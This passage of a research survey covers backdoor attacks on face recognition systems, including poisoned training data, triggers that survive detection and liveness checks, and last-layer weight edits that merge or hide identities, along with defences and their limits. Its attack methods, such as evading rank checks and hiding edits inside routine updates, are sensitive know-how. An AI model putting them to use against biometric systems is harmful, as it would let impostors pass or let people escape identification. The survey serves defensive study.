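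In a collection of five million photographs, a poisoning rate of 0.0005 would mean 2,500 altered pictures, all labelled with one person's name. Le Roux and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of pictures per person. A limit of 500 would keep this attack to a rate of 0.0001, at which it failed. However, their experiment with shuffled labels suggests a way around the limit, because it spread the altered pictures over many names and still produced an all-to-one backdoor. That experiment used a high poisoning rate, and it is unclear whether the method works at a low one. Le Roux and colleagues also tested early identity pruning, which removes suspicious people from the data during training.

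### Whether the trigger survives the rest of the system

The success rates above come from extractors tested alone, on pictures already cropped and aligned. In a complete system, a face detector first finds the face and its landmarks, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. The system uses these landmarks to straighten the picture, and an antispoofer, the liveness detection network, decides whether the face is live. The extractor processes the picture only after these stages, and a trigger may be lost at any of them.

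Le Roux and colleagues combined two face detectors, two antispoofers and five extractors into 20 pipelines, with a backdoor in one network at a time. They drew the test pictures from 256 people, which gave more than two million pairs of different people. To measure the whole attack, they defined a survival rate:

survival rate = share of faces detected × share passed as live × share of pairs matched

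One example is the small-patch backdoor in MobileFaceNet, in a pipeline with a MobileNetV1 face detector and an antispoofer called AENet. The detector found 99.0% of the faces with the trigger, the antispoofer passed 20.5% of those, and the extractor matched 97.8% of the remaining pairs. The survival rate is 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978, or 19.8%. The attack almost always worked on the extractor alone, but it fails about four times out of five in the full pipeline, nearly always because the antispoofer rejects the face.

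The formula counts the antispoofer only once, for the attacker's login. The insider also has to get past it once, at enrolment, which might take several attempts.

As Le Roux and colleagues label the results, AENet wrongly rejected 96.0% of live faces without a trigger in this pipeline, even though nobody had tampered with it. MobileNetV2, the other untampered antispoofer, rejected 85.4%. The AENet figure casts doubt on the antispoofer's part in the results. A system that rejected 96% of honest users could not be deployed, and the figure contradicts their test of AENet alone, in which it could hold both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances to 2.8%.

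A labelling mistake seems more likely. The same column gives much lower figures for backdoored antispoofers (7.9% to 21.0% for AENet), but Le Roux and colleagues tested those models on fake faces instead of live ones. All the numbers make sense if the column gives the share of faces without a trigger that passed as live, which would be 96% of the live faces and 8% to 21% of the fakes. In that case AENet works properly, and the patch cuts the pass rate of live faces from 96% to 20.5% by making them look fake. If the label is correct, the survival rates were measured on a system that nobody would use.

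When Le Roux and colleagues added a filter that rejects poor-quality pictures before they reach the antispoofer, the survival rate of the small-patch attack rose from 19.8% to 51.3%, and the antispoofer's pass rate rose from 20.5% to 59.4%. The filter removed only about a tenth of the faces. Even if the antispoofer would have rejected every one of them, removing them could have raised its pass rate only to 20.5 / 0.903, or 22.7%, so the two tests must have differed in some other way.

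The matching threshold was also lenient. Two different people with a patch that MobileFaceNet had never learned matched 3.3% of the time, which is 330 times NIST's current maximum FMR. A stricter threshold would probably do little to separate faces that a backdoor maps to a region reserved for the trigger, but it could sharply reduce the success of attacks where an extractor without a backdoor confuses two similar-looking pictures.

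### Backdoors in the face detector and the antispoofer

The next table compares backdoor survival rates in the three networks. All the pipelines use MobileFaceNet as the extractor. The column headings list the face detector first and the antispoofer second. In every case, both the insider and the attacker present the trigger.

| Backdoor and trigger | MobileNetV1, AENet | MobileNetV1, MobileNetV2 | ResNet50, AENet | ResNet50, MobileNetV2 |
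|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor, small patch | 19.8% | 20.8% | 18.3% | 19.9% |
| Extractor, wave pattern | 71.3% | 68.4% | 77.1% | 66.2% |
| Antispoofer, small patch | 1.2% | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Antispoofer, glasses | 52.5% | 40.3% | 51.5% | 40.8% |
| Antispoofer, wave pattern | 82.5% | 79.9% | 84.9% | 77.9% |
| Detector sees a false face, wave pattern | 71.8% | 73.5% | 70.1% | 83.2% |
| Detector tilts the face, wave pattern | 93.4% | 0.9% | 90.6% | 1.4% |

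The wave pattern has high survival rates in every setting, partly because it is less likely than a patch to make a live face look fake. But it is also the hardest trigger to put on a live face, so these rates are weak evidence of how well an attacker would do in front of a camera.

Le Roux and colleagues conclude that the extractor may not be the best network to attack, and the table partly supports this. With the wave pattern, a backdoor in the antispoofer survived more often than one in the extractor in all four pipelines, even though the antispoofer attack left the extractor clean. In the first pipeline, the clean extractor matched 89.6% of the surviving pairs, apparently because the pattern makes different people look alike. Better extractors are less prone to this confusion. With the ResNet50 detector and AENet, the survival rate was 91.5% for RobFaceNet but 20.5% for IRSE50, the most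 accurate of the five extractors. A customer with a good extractor and a strict threshold would be less vulnerable to this particular attack.

An attacker can also use a backdoored antispoofer more simply, by holding up a photograph of the victim with the trigger on it. A clean extractor then only has to recognise the victim, so this attack needs no insider. The survival rate does not measure it. When tested alone, the backdoored antispoofers passed at least 99.9% of fake faces with the trigger, and they remained about as accurate as clean ones on other pictures. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* points out that antispoofers need a great deal of training data, which gives attackers a chance to poison it, and that few researchers have studied the problem. Le Roux and colleagues tested two antispoofers, both simple networks trained on public pictures,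 and commercial ones may behave differently.

They also planted two kinds of backdoor in the face detector. The first makes the detector identify a printed pattern as a face, so the system crops out the pattern and treats it as the person's face. When the insider and the attacker showed the same pattern, the extractor matched them about 99% of the time, because it was comparing two pictures of the same thing. Here too, the main obstacle is the antispoofer.

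The second backdoor makes the detector report landmark positions as if the head had turned by 30 degrees, so the system tilts the face when it tries to straighten it. The antispoofer and the extractor were not trained on such pictures, and their outputs become unreliable. Whether this single backdoor can defeat the whole system depends heavily on the antispoofer. The attack had survival rates of over 90% with AENet, the highest in the table, but it almost never worked with MobileNetV2, which passed only about 2% of the tilted faces.

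### Tests in front of a camera

Le Roux and colleagues also tried some of the triggers with a real camera. They printed on white paper the pattern that the detector mistakes for a face. When an insider enrolled with it and an attacker then showed the same pattern, the attack survived more than 95% of the time. The tilting attack was unstable because the detector kept switching between the right and wrong landmarks. They did not calculate a survival rate for it.

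The researchers poisoned the training data of a MobileFaceNet extractor with photographs of an ordinary beige sticky note, which served as the trigger. The backdoor worked 100% of the time on image files. They then photographed ten people holding the note, in nine sessions over two days, and ran the pictures through a complete system. The survival rate was about 70% when both pictures in a pair came from the same day, but around 20% when they came from different days, probably because the lighting and other conditions had changed.

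The lower figure is closer to a real attack, since an insider would usually enrol well before the attacker arrives. It is still high enough to be useful if the system allows several tries. Five independent tries would give the attacker a 67% chance, but real tries would share the same lighting and enrolled picture, so the true chance is probably lower. The note stopped working when a hand hid two of its sides or when someone drew a large circle on it. The test shows that an everyday object can activate an extractor backdoor, but the percentages are rough because it involved only ten people and two days.

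### Encoders trained without labels

Some face networks are trained with self-supervision, which means they learn to describe faces from a large collection of unlabelled pictures. Customers later adapt these networks to their own tasks. Because the training pictures have no labels to falsify, an attacker needs another way to make the network associate the trigger with the intended result.

In *FIDA*, the attacker is an untrusted service provider with full access to the weights of a clean, trained face encoder. They also have face pictures and a few reference pictures with the characteristic that the trigger should imitate. The attacker continues the encoder's training to implant the backdoor, then passes the encoder on to a customer. The backdoor has to survive the customer's further training, whose purpose the attacker doesn't know. The attack requires more control than poisoning a data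 set, but one compromised encoder could carry the backdoor into many products.

### Fingerprint networks

The experiments above all concern faces, and the literature seems to contain no comparable study of a backdoor in a neural fingerprint extractor. Poisoning works on the same principle for any kind of image, so a network that outputs fingerprint embeddings should in theory be vulnerable too. A network that finds minutiae is a less certain case, because the attacker would have to train it to output a whole set of false points in the right places. A physical trigger would also have to show up on a sensor that records little except ridges. Without fingerprint experiments, the near-100% success rates for faces can't be assumed to apply to fingerprints.

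## Backdoors made by editing an extractor's weights

Poisoning works only during training, but an attacker with access to a finished extractor can change its weights directly. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that such changes bypass any check on the training data. The attacker may not need to be an expert, since *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose language model planted working backdoors in several networks by editing their weights.

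Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, described an early attack of this kind on face recognition. It searched for weight changes that had the desired effect. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, reported that it succeeded about 37% of the time on average. Their own method replaced the search with a short calculation that changes only the extractor's last layer, and its success rates were mostly above 90%.

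The attacker has a copy of the weights and some photographs of the target, but no training data or pictures of anyone else. The attacker doesn't know who will enrol later and can't control the camera. Editing the weights requires no retraining. The attack also needs no trigger, because the target's ordinary face causes the error. Not needing a trigger would be useful at a border crossing, where an officer can ask travellers to take off their glasses or hat.

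### Merged and shattered identities

One of the edit's two possible effects is merging, which makes the extractor give two people similar embeddings, so the matcher treats them as one person. Either person could then travel on the other's passport, whereas the one-to-one backdoor planted by poisoning works in only one direction.

Shattering stops one person's photographs from matching each other. An airport camera system searching for that person would not find them, and the police could not use the system to link sightings of them on two different streets.

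### Removing a direction from the embedding space

An extractor's last layer usually multiplies a long list of numbers by a matrix of weights to produce the embedding. Zehavi and colleagues multiply this matrix by a second one that removes a single direction from every embedding. The product is the same size as the original matrix, so the edited network has the same layers and number of weights as the original network.

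Removing a direction is called projection. A lamp directly overhead does this to an object when it casts a shadow on the floor, because the shadow keeps the object's horizontal position and loses its height. If u is the direction to remove, written as a list of numbers with length 1, an embedding v becomes

v − (v · u) u

Suppose that Ann's embedding is (1, 0, 0), Bea's is (0, 1, 0) and Cleo's is (0, 0, 1). All three are at right angles, so every pair has a cosine similarity of 0. To merge Ann and Bea, the attacker removes the direction in which they differ, (1, −1, 0). This list has length √2, so the formula works out as follows:

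Ann: (1, 0, 0) − ½ (1, −1, 0) = (½, ½, 0)

Bea: (0, 1, 0) + ½ (1, −1, 0) = (½, ½, 0)

Ann's and Bea's embeddings are now at the same point, so their similarity has risen from 0 to 1. Cleo's embedding has no component in the removed direction, so it stays at (0, 0, 1) and still has a similarity of 0 with the other two.

To shatter an identity, the attacker removes the direction that the person's photographs have in common. Suppose two photographs of Dan give (0.1, 0, 0.995) and (−0.1, 0, 0.995), which have a similarity of 0.98. Removing the vertical direction leaves (0.1, 0, 0) and (−0.1, 0, 0). These point in opposite directions, so their similarity is −1.

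Only the small difference between the two photographs, perhaps due to lighting or expression, remains in Dan's embeddings. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the matcher treats these short remainders like any other embeddings. With 512 numbers, the remainders of different photographs point in many directions and are usually nearly at right angles to each other, not opposite, so their similarity is near 0, which is still too low for a match.

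### Why other people still match

In three dimensions this edit would harm many bystanders, since a randomly chosen embedding loses a third of its squared length on average when one direction disappears. With 512 dimensions it loses 1/512, or about 0.2%. If two photographs of the same person have a similarity of s and the edit removes a share r of their squared length, the new similarity is about

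1 − (1 − s) / (1 − r)

If a bystander's photographs have a similarity of 0.7 and r = 1/512, the edit lowers the similarity only to 0.699. The effect is larger for someone who resembles a shattered target. If this person's embeddings have a similarity of 0.5 with the removed direction, r is 0.25 and the similarity of their photographs falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

Merging also spreads out the photographs of the two people it joins. Each of them is at about 45 degrees to the removed direction, so r is about 0.5 and a similarity of 0.7 falls to 0.4, which leaves some merged pairs below the threshold. Zehavi and colleagues partly correct this with another linear adjustment, but it slightly increases the distortion for everyone else.

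### Experiments on FaceNet

Zehavi and colleagues tested the edit on two versions of FaceNet, an extractor with 512-number embeddings. One was trained on the VGGFace2 photo collection and the other on CASIA-WebFace. They took their targets from a separate collection of celebrity photographs, using 90% of each person's pictures to calculate the edit and the rest to test it.

They measured accuracy for everyone else on LFW, with 3,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people. They also used SLLFW, a harder version in which the different people look alike. Each success rate in the table is an average over 100 attacks on randomly chosen targets.

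| Training data | Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after shattering | Shattering success | Accuracy after merging | Merging success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

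Merging did worse on SLLFW because the threshold was stricter. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on each test set, and telling SLLFW's lookalikes apart requires a stricter one. A stricter threshold rejects more merged pairs, but it also makes a shattered person's photographs even less likely to match.

They then anonymised ten celebrities one at a time, using the VGGFace2 version and LFW. The system failed to match two photographs of the same celebrity between 97.02% and 98.31% of the time, and accuracy for other people fell by at most 0.10 percentage points, or about six extra errors in 6,000 pairs. They also merged Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson, and the system took them for the same person 98.47% of the time. The success rate was almost the same for three other pairs of dissimilar celebrities, so looking different does not seem to prevent two people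 from being merged.

Several attackers could edit the same extractor without knowing about each other. When Zehavi and colleagues put all ten anonymity backdoors into one network, each still worked at least 96.39% of the time, and accuracy for other people fell from 99.35% to 98.87%. Accuracy falls further as the number of targets grows. Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026) repeated the attack on FaceNet in a workshop paper, *WIP*. Merging 40 pairs reduced accuracy from 99.8% to 89.8%, while shattering 40 people reduced it by about 3 percentage points. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would therefore choose only a few targets.

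### Stricter thresholds and newer extractors

These experiments do not show how well merging works in a system with a strict false match rate (FMR). At NIST's current maximum of 1 in 10,000, a test with 3,000 pairs of different people would produce 0.3 false matches on average, too few to set a threshold. The SLLFW results suggest that a stricter threshold would make merging succeed less often and shattering more often. Zehavi and colleagues also compared stored photographs only in pairs, so they did not test one-to-many identification or a complete system with a camera and liveness detection. The geometry should apply to fingerprint embeddings too, but all the tests used faces.

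The edit doesn't transfer unchanged from FaceNet, which dates from 2015, to other extractors. Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025), in *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*, examined several leading pretrained systems and found that their embeddings lie close to a lower-dimensional space, which made the basic edit less effective. However, they propose a way for the attacker to overcome this problem, and they call the accidental protection a weak defence.

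Privacy researchers have produced the shattering effect on newer extractors by a different method, to make a system forget people who ask not to be recognised. Zakharov (2025) explains in *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* that deleting someone's training photographs isn't enough, because an open-set extractor also recognises people it wasn't trained on. Zakharov therefore trains the network further to push the embeddings of that person's photographs apart.

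Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues tested this and other methods on 1,000 people at once in *Damnatio Memoriae* (2026). With one of Zakharov's methods and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the share of comparisons between new photographs of the same forgotten person that matched fell from 91.2% to 12.8%. For a control group of other people, the share of same-person comparisons that matched fell only from 98.8% to 98.0%.

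Accuracy fell more in identification. In a search of more than 50,000 enrolled people, the system correctly identified members of the control group 64.9% of the time, down from 74.4%. An edit that looks harmless in one-to-one tests could therefore do more damage in a large search. But these networks had extra training and many more targets, so the figures don't show how much a last-layer edit for one person would reduce accuracy.

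### Why accuracy benchmarks miss the edit

Suppose an auditor tests a shattered extractor on LFW and measures 99.32% accuracy. The original would have scored 99.35%, about two fewer errors in 6,000 pairs. Without the original, the auditor has no reason to expect the higher figure. The two clean versions of FaceNet differed by 1.05 percentage points, 35 times the difference here.

The benchmark may not contain the target. Even if ten of its 6,000 pairs showed the shattered person, failing on all ten would reduce accuracy by only 0.17 percentage points. A merged pair is even harder to find, because the test has to compare those two people with each other. The 5,749 people in LFW form about 16.5 million possible pairs, of which the test uses 3,000. If both targets were in the collection, a random selection of pairs would have about a 1 in 5,500 chance of including theirs.

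A larger benchmark would still average over many people, while the edit affects only one or two. A high score is evidence that an extractor works well for most people, but it doesn't guarantee that the extractor works for any particular person.

An operator could instead test the people who will use the system. Comparing several photographs of each employee would reveal a shattered identity. To find two employees who had been merged, the operator could compare every employee with every other. A company of 1,000 would need 499,500 comparisons, which a computer can do easily. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, about 50 pairs would match by accident, so the operator would need several photographs of each person to find a pair that matches consistently. This test would miss an employee whom the attacker had merged with an outsider, since the operator has no photographs of the outsider.

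### Checking the weights

The basic edit lowers the rank of the last layer's weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions in the matrix's output. In the example, removing (1, −1, 0) makes the first two numbers of every embedding equal, so all the embeddings lie in a plane and the rank falls from 3 to 2. In FaceNet it would fall from 512 to 511. Ordinary training is noisy and almost always produces a matrix of full rank, so a missing direction is suspicious. An auditor can check the rank from the weight file alone, without photographs or a clean copy.

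However, Zehavi and colleagues found that an attacker can adapt the edit to keep the matrix at full rank. A low rank is therefore a warning sign, but checking the rank can't rule out a backdoor.

A trusted copy of the weights allows a much stronger check. Comparing its hash with that of the deployed weights will reveal any later edit, but not a backdoor that was already in the trusted copy.

The check also fails if the customer has no trusted version to compare with. Companies often download a public extractor and fine-tune it (train it a little further for their own purpose), and many retrain only the last layer. An attacker could publish an edited extractor and describe it as a fine-tuned version. Its hash would differ from the original's, as any fine-tuned version's would. Khan and colleagues add that an attacker could make the edit at the same time as a regular update, and that the operator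 can't learn from a changed hash whose identity the attacker targeted.

Comparing the old and new weights could reveal more. In the basic shattering edit, the difference between the two matrices affects the embeddings in only one direction, whereas honest fine-tuning would normally change them in many. That direction is the target's average embedding, so an operator could look for the enrolled person closest to it. Zehavi and colleagues did not test this comparison, and further training after the edit could obscure the pattern.

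### Comparing two layers of the same extractor

Khan and colleagues developed a defence that needs no clean copy of the extractor. The edit changes only the last layer, so the layers before it still process the target's face correctly. Their program compares each pair of photographs twice, once using the output of a deep, unedited layer and once using the final embeddings. The program raises an alarm if one comparison strongly indicates the same person and the other strongly indicates different people.

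The program needs only 64 pairs of photographs of the same person and 64 pairs of different people to learn which similarities are normal at each layer. Khan and colleagues tested it on 2,000 edited copies of FaceNet, half with one merged pair and half with four shattered people. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 95.6% of the copies with a merged pair and 92.0% of those with shattered people. A border crossing with 10,000 travellers a day would have about ten false alarms daily at that rate. Reducing the rate to 0.01% would leave about one a day, and the program would still catch 92.5% of the copies with a merged pair.

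The defence works less well when the attacker merges two people who look alike, because the deeper layer may not distinguish them either. It also depends on the attacker not changing that layer. An attacker who retrains the whole network, as the privacy researchers do, could change both layers, and both comparisons might then give the same wrong answer.

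## Tests of methods for finding and removing backdoors

A company that trains its own extractor can inspect every training picture. A customer who buys a finished extractor has only the weights, and one who rents a recognition service sees only its outputs. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection on Open-Set Classification* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) compares ten older detectors by what they require. Only one was published with tests on open-set recognition, and it needs clean reference networks as well as clean photographs. The table sorts the main methods in a similar way.

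| What the defender needs | What the defence does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The training data | Looks for pictures or people that stand out from the rest | Activation clustering, spectral signatures, early identity pruning |
| The weights and some clean photographs | Searches for a pattern that activates a backdoor | Neural Cleanse, the search for physical triggers |
| The weights and several clean networks | Checks whether the suspect's weights are unusual | Weight comparison |
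| A second extractor, not necessarily clean | Checks whether both extractors give matching embeddings | Model pairing |
| The outputs and some clean photographs | Blends each picture with others and checks whether the output hardly changes | STRIP |
| Only the incoming pictures | Looks for a visible trigger | TrueBiometric |

The methods in the first three rows check the data or the network before deployment. The others check each picture as it arrives, so they may stop an attack but can't show in advance that an extractor is safe.

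In *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, Unnervik (2024) measured how the weights of clean networks are distributed and looked for networks whose weights deviate from that distribution. This method would suit a testing laboratory better than a customer, because a customer who already has several clean networks could use one of them.

### Detectors that expect a list of names

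Neural Cleanse, one of the best-known backdoor detectors, takes each name a classifier can output and searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier give that name to many different people. If most names need a pattern that covers a third of the picture but the name Carl needs only a small square, the square is probably a trigger.

A finished extractor has no list of identities to test. A customer could test the enrolled people instead, but an all-to-one backdoor maps triggered inputs to a region of the embedding space where nobody has a template until the insider enrols. A one-to-one backdoor's trigger works for only one attacker, so the defender would have to search separately for every pair of attacker and victim. The work then grows with the square of the number of people, as Unnervik and colleagues point out for a related detector. For 10,000 people, that means about 100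 million searches instead of 10,000.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both examine the training pictures labeled with each name, using features from one of the network's last layers. Activation clustering checks whether these features separate the pictures into two groups, such as real pictures of Carl and pictures of other people with the trigger. The spectral signatures method looks for pictures whose features lie unusually far from the average in one direction.

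An extractor's training data is labelled with names, so its developer could try both methods, but a customer with only the finished weights could not. The methods also need enough poisoned pictures under one name to form a visible group, and the shuffled labels that Le Roux and colleagues used would leave only a few under each name. A newer detector, CCA-UD, also starts by clustering the training data, according to *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026). The survey adds that detectors of adversarial faces have a similar weakness, since they have worked only with a small set of people who stay the same between training and testing.

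### Comparing two extractors

Khan and colleagues' defence compares two layers of one extractor, while model pairing compares two separate extractors. These can have different designs and training data, and the defender doesn't need to know whether either is clean.

Because the two extractors describe the same face with different numbers, Unnervik and colleagues add a translator, a single layer that converts an embedding e from the first extractor into the format of the second:

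translated embedding = We + c

Training adjusts the matrix W and the list c to make the translated embeddings of ordinary photographs as similar as possible to the second extractor's embeddings of the same photographs. This simple formula can work because networks trained for the same task tend to arrange people's embeddings in similar ways.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers. The first extractor gives (1, 0) for Lena and (0, 1) for Marc, and the second gives (0, 1) for Lena and (−1, 0) for Marc. The second extractor's embeddings are the first's rotated by 90 degrees, so the translator changes (x, y) into (−y, x). When Lena looks into the camera, the translator changes the first extractor's (1, 0) into (0, 1). The second extractor also outputs (0, 1) for her, so the cosine similarity is 1.

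Now Lena shows a trigger that makes the first extractor output Marc's embedding, (0, 1), which the translator turns into (−1, 0). The second extractor doesn't have the backdoor and still outputs Lena's embedding, which in its case is (0, 1). The similarity therefore falls to 0, and the system flags the picture. Investigators also get a lead, because one embedding points to Lena and the other to Marc.

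Training the translator took seconds on a consumer graphics processor. Unnervik and colleagues used a collection of about 70,000 unlabelled faces, but about 13,000 of them were enough.

The tests used FaceNet networks with one-to-one backdoors, trained on CASIA-WebFace, which contains almost 500,000 pictures of more than 10,000 people. The trigger, added digitally, was either a large checkerboard on the cheek or a small white square in the middle of the face. Twenty-three networks with the large trigger and six with the small one learned both the backdoor and their ordinary task well enough to be kept. The partner networks were clean FaceNets, FaceNets with a different backdoor, and an off-the-shelf InsightFace model trained on about 600,000 people.

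The table shows the share of triggered pictures that the pairs missed. The column headings give the share of ordinary pictures that the pairs wrongly flagged, which depends on the threshold. Ranges cover both directions of translation.

| Trigger | Partner | 0.1% wrongly flagged | 1% wrongly flagged | 5% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Clean FaceNet | 14.5–43.3% | 0.6–1.5% | 0% |
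| Large | InsightFace | 75.6–91.3% | 36.6–49.3% | 1.9–12.8% |
| Large | FaceNet with a different backdoor | 76.5% | 31.2% | 2.0% |
| Small | Clean FaceNet | 37.0–47.4% | 11.1–13.2% | 4.2–4.4% |
| Small | InsightFace | 77.2–80.0% | 32.4–33.2% | 4.9–6.6% |
| Small | FaceNet with a different backdoor | 42.9% | 12.2% | 3.6% |

At the middle threshold, the pairs missed 22% of triggered pictures on average. The most lenient threshold makes the method nearly useless, and the strictest would cause about 50 false alarms a day in a building that 1,000 people each enter once a day. Some detections at the strictest threshold are also unrelated to a backdoor, since pairs of clean extractors flagged 13% to 31% of the triggered pictures, apparently because the pattern itself disturbs recognition.

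Unnervik and colleagues suspect that the method would work better against more effective backdoors, which move the embedding further from where it should be. Some of their backdoors were weak, but they have not yet tested whether this explains the method's results.

The defence still worked when the two extractors had different backdoors, because a trigger for one did not activate the other. It fails if both have the same backdoor, with the same trigger and the same people, because both embeddings then move to the victim's position and match after translation. Unnervik and colleagues consider this hard to arrange when the extractors come from different suppliers, but two suppliers who train on the same poisoned dataset could unknowingly pass on the same backdoor.

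In the tests, the best partner for a backdoored FaceNet was a clean FaceNet with the same design and the same training data, apart from the poisoned pictures. A customer who chooses a similar partner for its accuracy therefore runs a greater risk that both models were trained on the same poisoned data.

Model pairing also requires the system to run two networks on every picture. When an alarm is raised, the customer can't tell which network has the backdoor unless they already trust one, and the less accurate network limits the performance of the pair. The experiments used real open-set extractors but did not test a complete system with a camera or an attacker who knew about the second extractor. Le Roux and colleagues expect the method to work against all-to-one backdoors as well, but did not test this. They also write that at least one of the networks must be known to be clean, which is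 a stricter requirement than the results in the table suggest.

### Removing suspicious people during training

Le Roux and colleagues noticed that a network trained from scratch usually learns to match faces with a trigger faster than it learns ordinary faces, probably because a coloured square is a simpler pattern than a face. Their defence, early identity pruning, exploits this difference. After 500 batches of training, the program removes the person whose pictures the network already names most accurately. It then resets its counts and removes another person every 500 batches until it has removed ten. (The published pseudocode selects the lowest accuracy instead of the highest, apparently by mistake.)

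Le Roux and colleagues tested the program on the same five architectures they had attacked. It removed the poisoned identity early each time, and the attack success rate fell to zero by about batch 3,000. Each run also removed nine unpoisoned identities, a small loss in a collection of thousands. They describe the accuracy of the protected networks as "on-par" with normal training but give no figures for the difference.

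The experiment covers five networks but essentially one kind of attack, in which all the poisoned pictures are labelled as the same person. If the labels were shuffled, there would be no single person to remove. The defence may also fail when a developer continues training an existing network, as in the main attack experiments, because that network already recognises everyone in the data and the poisoned identity may not stand out. The researchers did not test the defence against an attacker who tried to avoid pruning.

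If the test used the 5% poisoning rate of the main experiments, it was also easy. In a collection of five million pictures, 250,000 would be labeled with the poisoned name, and a developer could find it by counting the pictures under each name.

Their other recommendation, a limit on the number of pictures per person, has to suit the size of the collection. The highest poisoning rate that an attacker can reach with one name is

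limit / total number of pictures

The limit of 500 pictures per person in the earlier example was for a collection of five million pictures. In CASIA-WebFace, the same limit would allow a poisoning rate of about 0.001, at which the attack nearly always worked. Reducing the rate to 0.0001, at which the attack failed, would require a limit of 50. The average person in the dataset has roughly that many pictures, so the developer would have to discard a lot of useful data.

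### Identifying a physical trigger

Most searches for backdoor triggers produce a blurry patch of coloured pixels, which doesn't tell a guard what to look for. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora use this patch to identify and name an object that could be the trigger. If the object is a hat, for example, a guard can ask visitors to take off their hats.

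The method has two stages. The first uses 200 clean photographs to find a pattern that makes the network output the target's name, favouring compact patterns with few edges. The second compares this pattern with pictures of 50 accessories, such as hats, sunglasses and false moustaches in various colours. The program pastes each accessory onto clean faces at the position and size that best fit the pattern, then ranks the accessories by how often the network outputs the target's name.

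The researchers tested 50 backdoored classifiers, each with a different accessory as its trigger. The defender's pictures showed similar accessories but not the same ones. The trigger's type and colour were among the method's top five guesses for 74% of the classifiers, compared with 56% for a brute-force search that tried every accessory at many positions and sizes. Adding 101 unrelated objects to the defender's collection widened the gap to 68% against 38%.

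The method did much worse on ten networks that responded only to two accessories worn together. It identified the right pair for 20% of them, while brute force found none. The pairs it suggested still activated the backdoor 89% of the time on average, so they were often close enough to be useful, such as a pair with the hat in a slightly different shade.

These figures apply only if the defender already knows that the network has a backdoor and whom it lets an attacker impersonate. Otherwise, the program has to repeat the search for every name. In tests with ten clean and ten backdoored networks, it caught 94% of the backdoored ones but also flagged half of the clean ones. At those rates, if one network in 100 had a backdoor, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct. Raj and colleagues suggest that the false alarms reveal accessories that fool a network even though nobody planted a backdoor.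 An operator would want to know about these weaknesses too, but they are not evidence of tampering.

All the networks were classifiers for a fixed list of 1,283 people, and the triggers were digital images of accessories rather than physical ones. A similar method could be used on an extractor, by searching for an accessory that brings many people's embeddings together, as an all-to-one backdoor does. Raj and colleagues did not test this, nor did they test their search against a backdoor designed to mislead it.

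### Looking for triggers with vision-language models

An operator can also search the pictures for triggers without examining the extractor. Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues tried an early version of this approach in *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (2022). They trained a network to recognise poisoned pictures and added noise to the ones it flagged. This reduced the attack success rate to at most 20% and lowered accuracy by up to 2.4%.

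TrueBiometric, by an overlapping team, replaces that network with vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures. In *From Detection to Correction*, Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) asked five commercial models whether each picture contained anything suspicious, such as a sticker, unnatural make-up or an accessory that looked digitally added. They treated a picture as poisoned if at least three models reported something.

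The test used 100 pictures from each of two face collections. A majority vote of the five models caught all 27 poisoned pictures, and wrongly flagged 5 of 90 clean ones in the first collection and 1 of 83 in the second. With only 27 poisoned pictures, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10% (with 95% confidence). Results for the individual models varied widely. On the first collection, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48% of the clean pictures and missed 30% of the poisoned ones, while GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on either collection and so did better than the majority vote. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

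The second half of TrueBiometric tries to repair flagged pictures by changing their pixels until a classifier trained only on clean pictures outputs the correct name. Wahida and colleagues report that this worked every time, but the test made success very likely. The program was given the correct name, and in one of the face collections it could change each pixel by up to 66% of the full brightness range. A program allowed to make changes that large can usually make a classifier output almost any name.

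A system at a real door doesn't know the visitor's correct name. If it used the name the visitor claims, the repair could make an impostor's picture more like the victim's. A company with a clean classifier could also use it for recognition instead of repairing pictures for a backdoored one.

The detection half is more promising, though the tests were far from a working system. Wahida and colleagues used classifiers and digitally altered pictures, and read the models' answers by hand. An ordinary pair of glasses or the beige sticky note from the earlier camera test would not look digitally added, so the models might let it pass. If the models flagged every such object, they would stop many honest users. Sending each face to five companies would also cause delays and privacy problems, which the researchers acknowledge. They did not test triggers chosen to evade these models.

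### Newer defences for general-purpose encoders

Some newer detectors don't need names because they are made for encoders trained without labels. *DeDe* (2024) trains a decoder that rebuilds a picture from its embedding, much as the inverters described earlier rebuild a face from a template. If a trigger has moved the embedding to the target's position, the rebuilt picture will look quite different from the original. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes another check on incoming pictures, for customers who use pretrained encoders of uncertain origin. Both papers address image encoders in general, so their results may not carry over to face extractors with strict matching thresholds.

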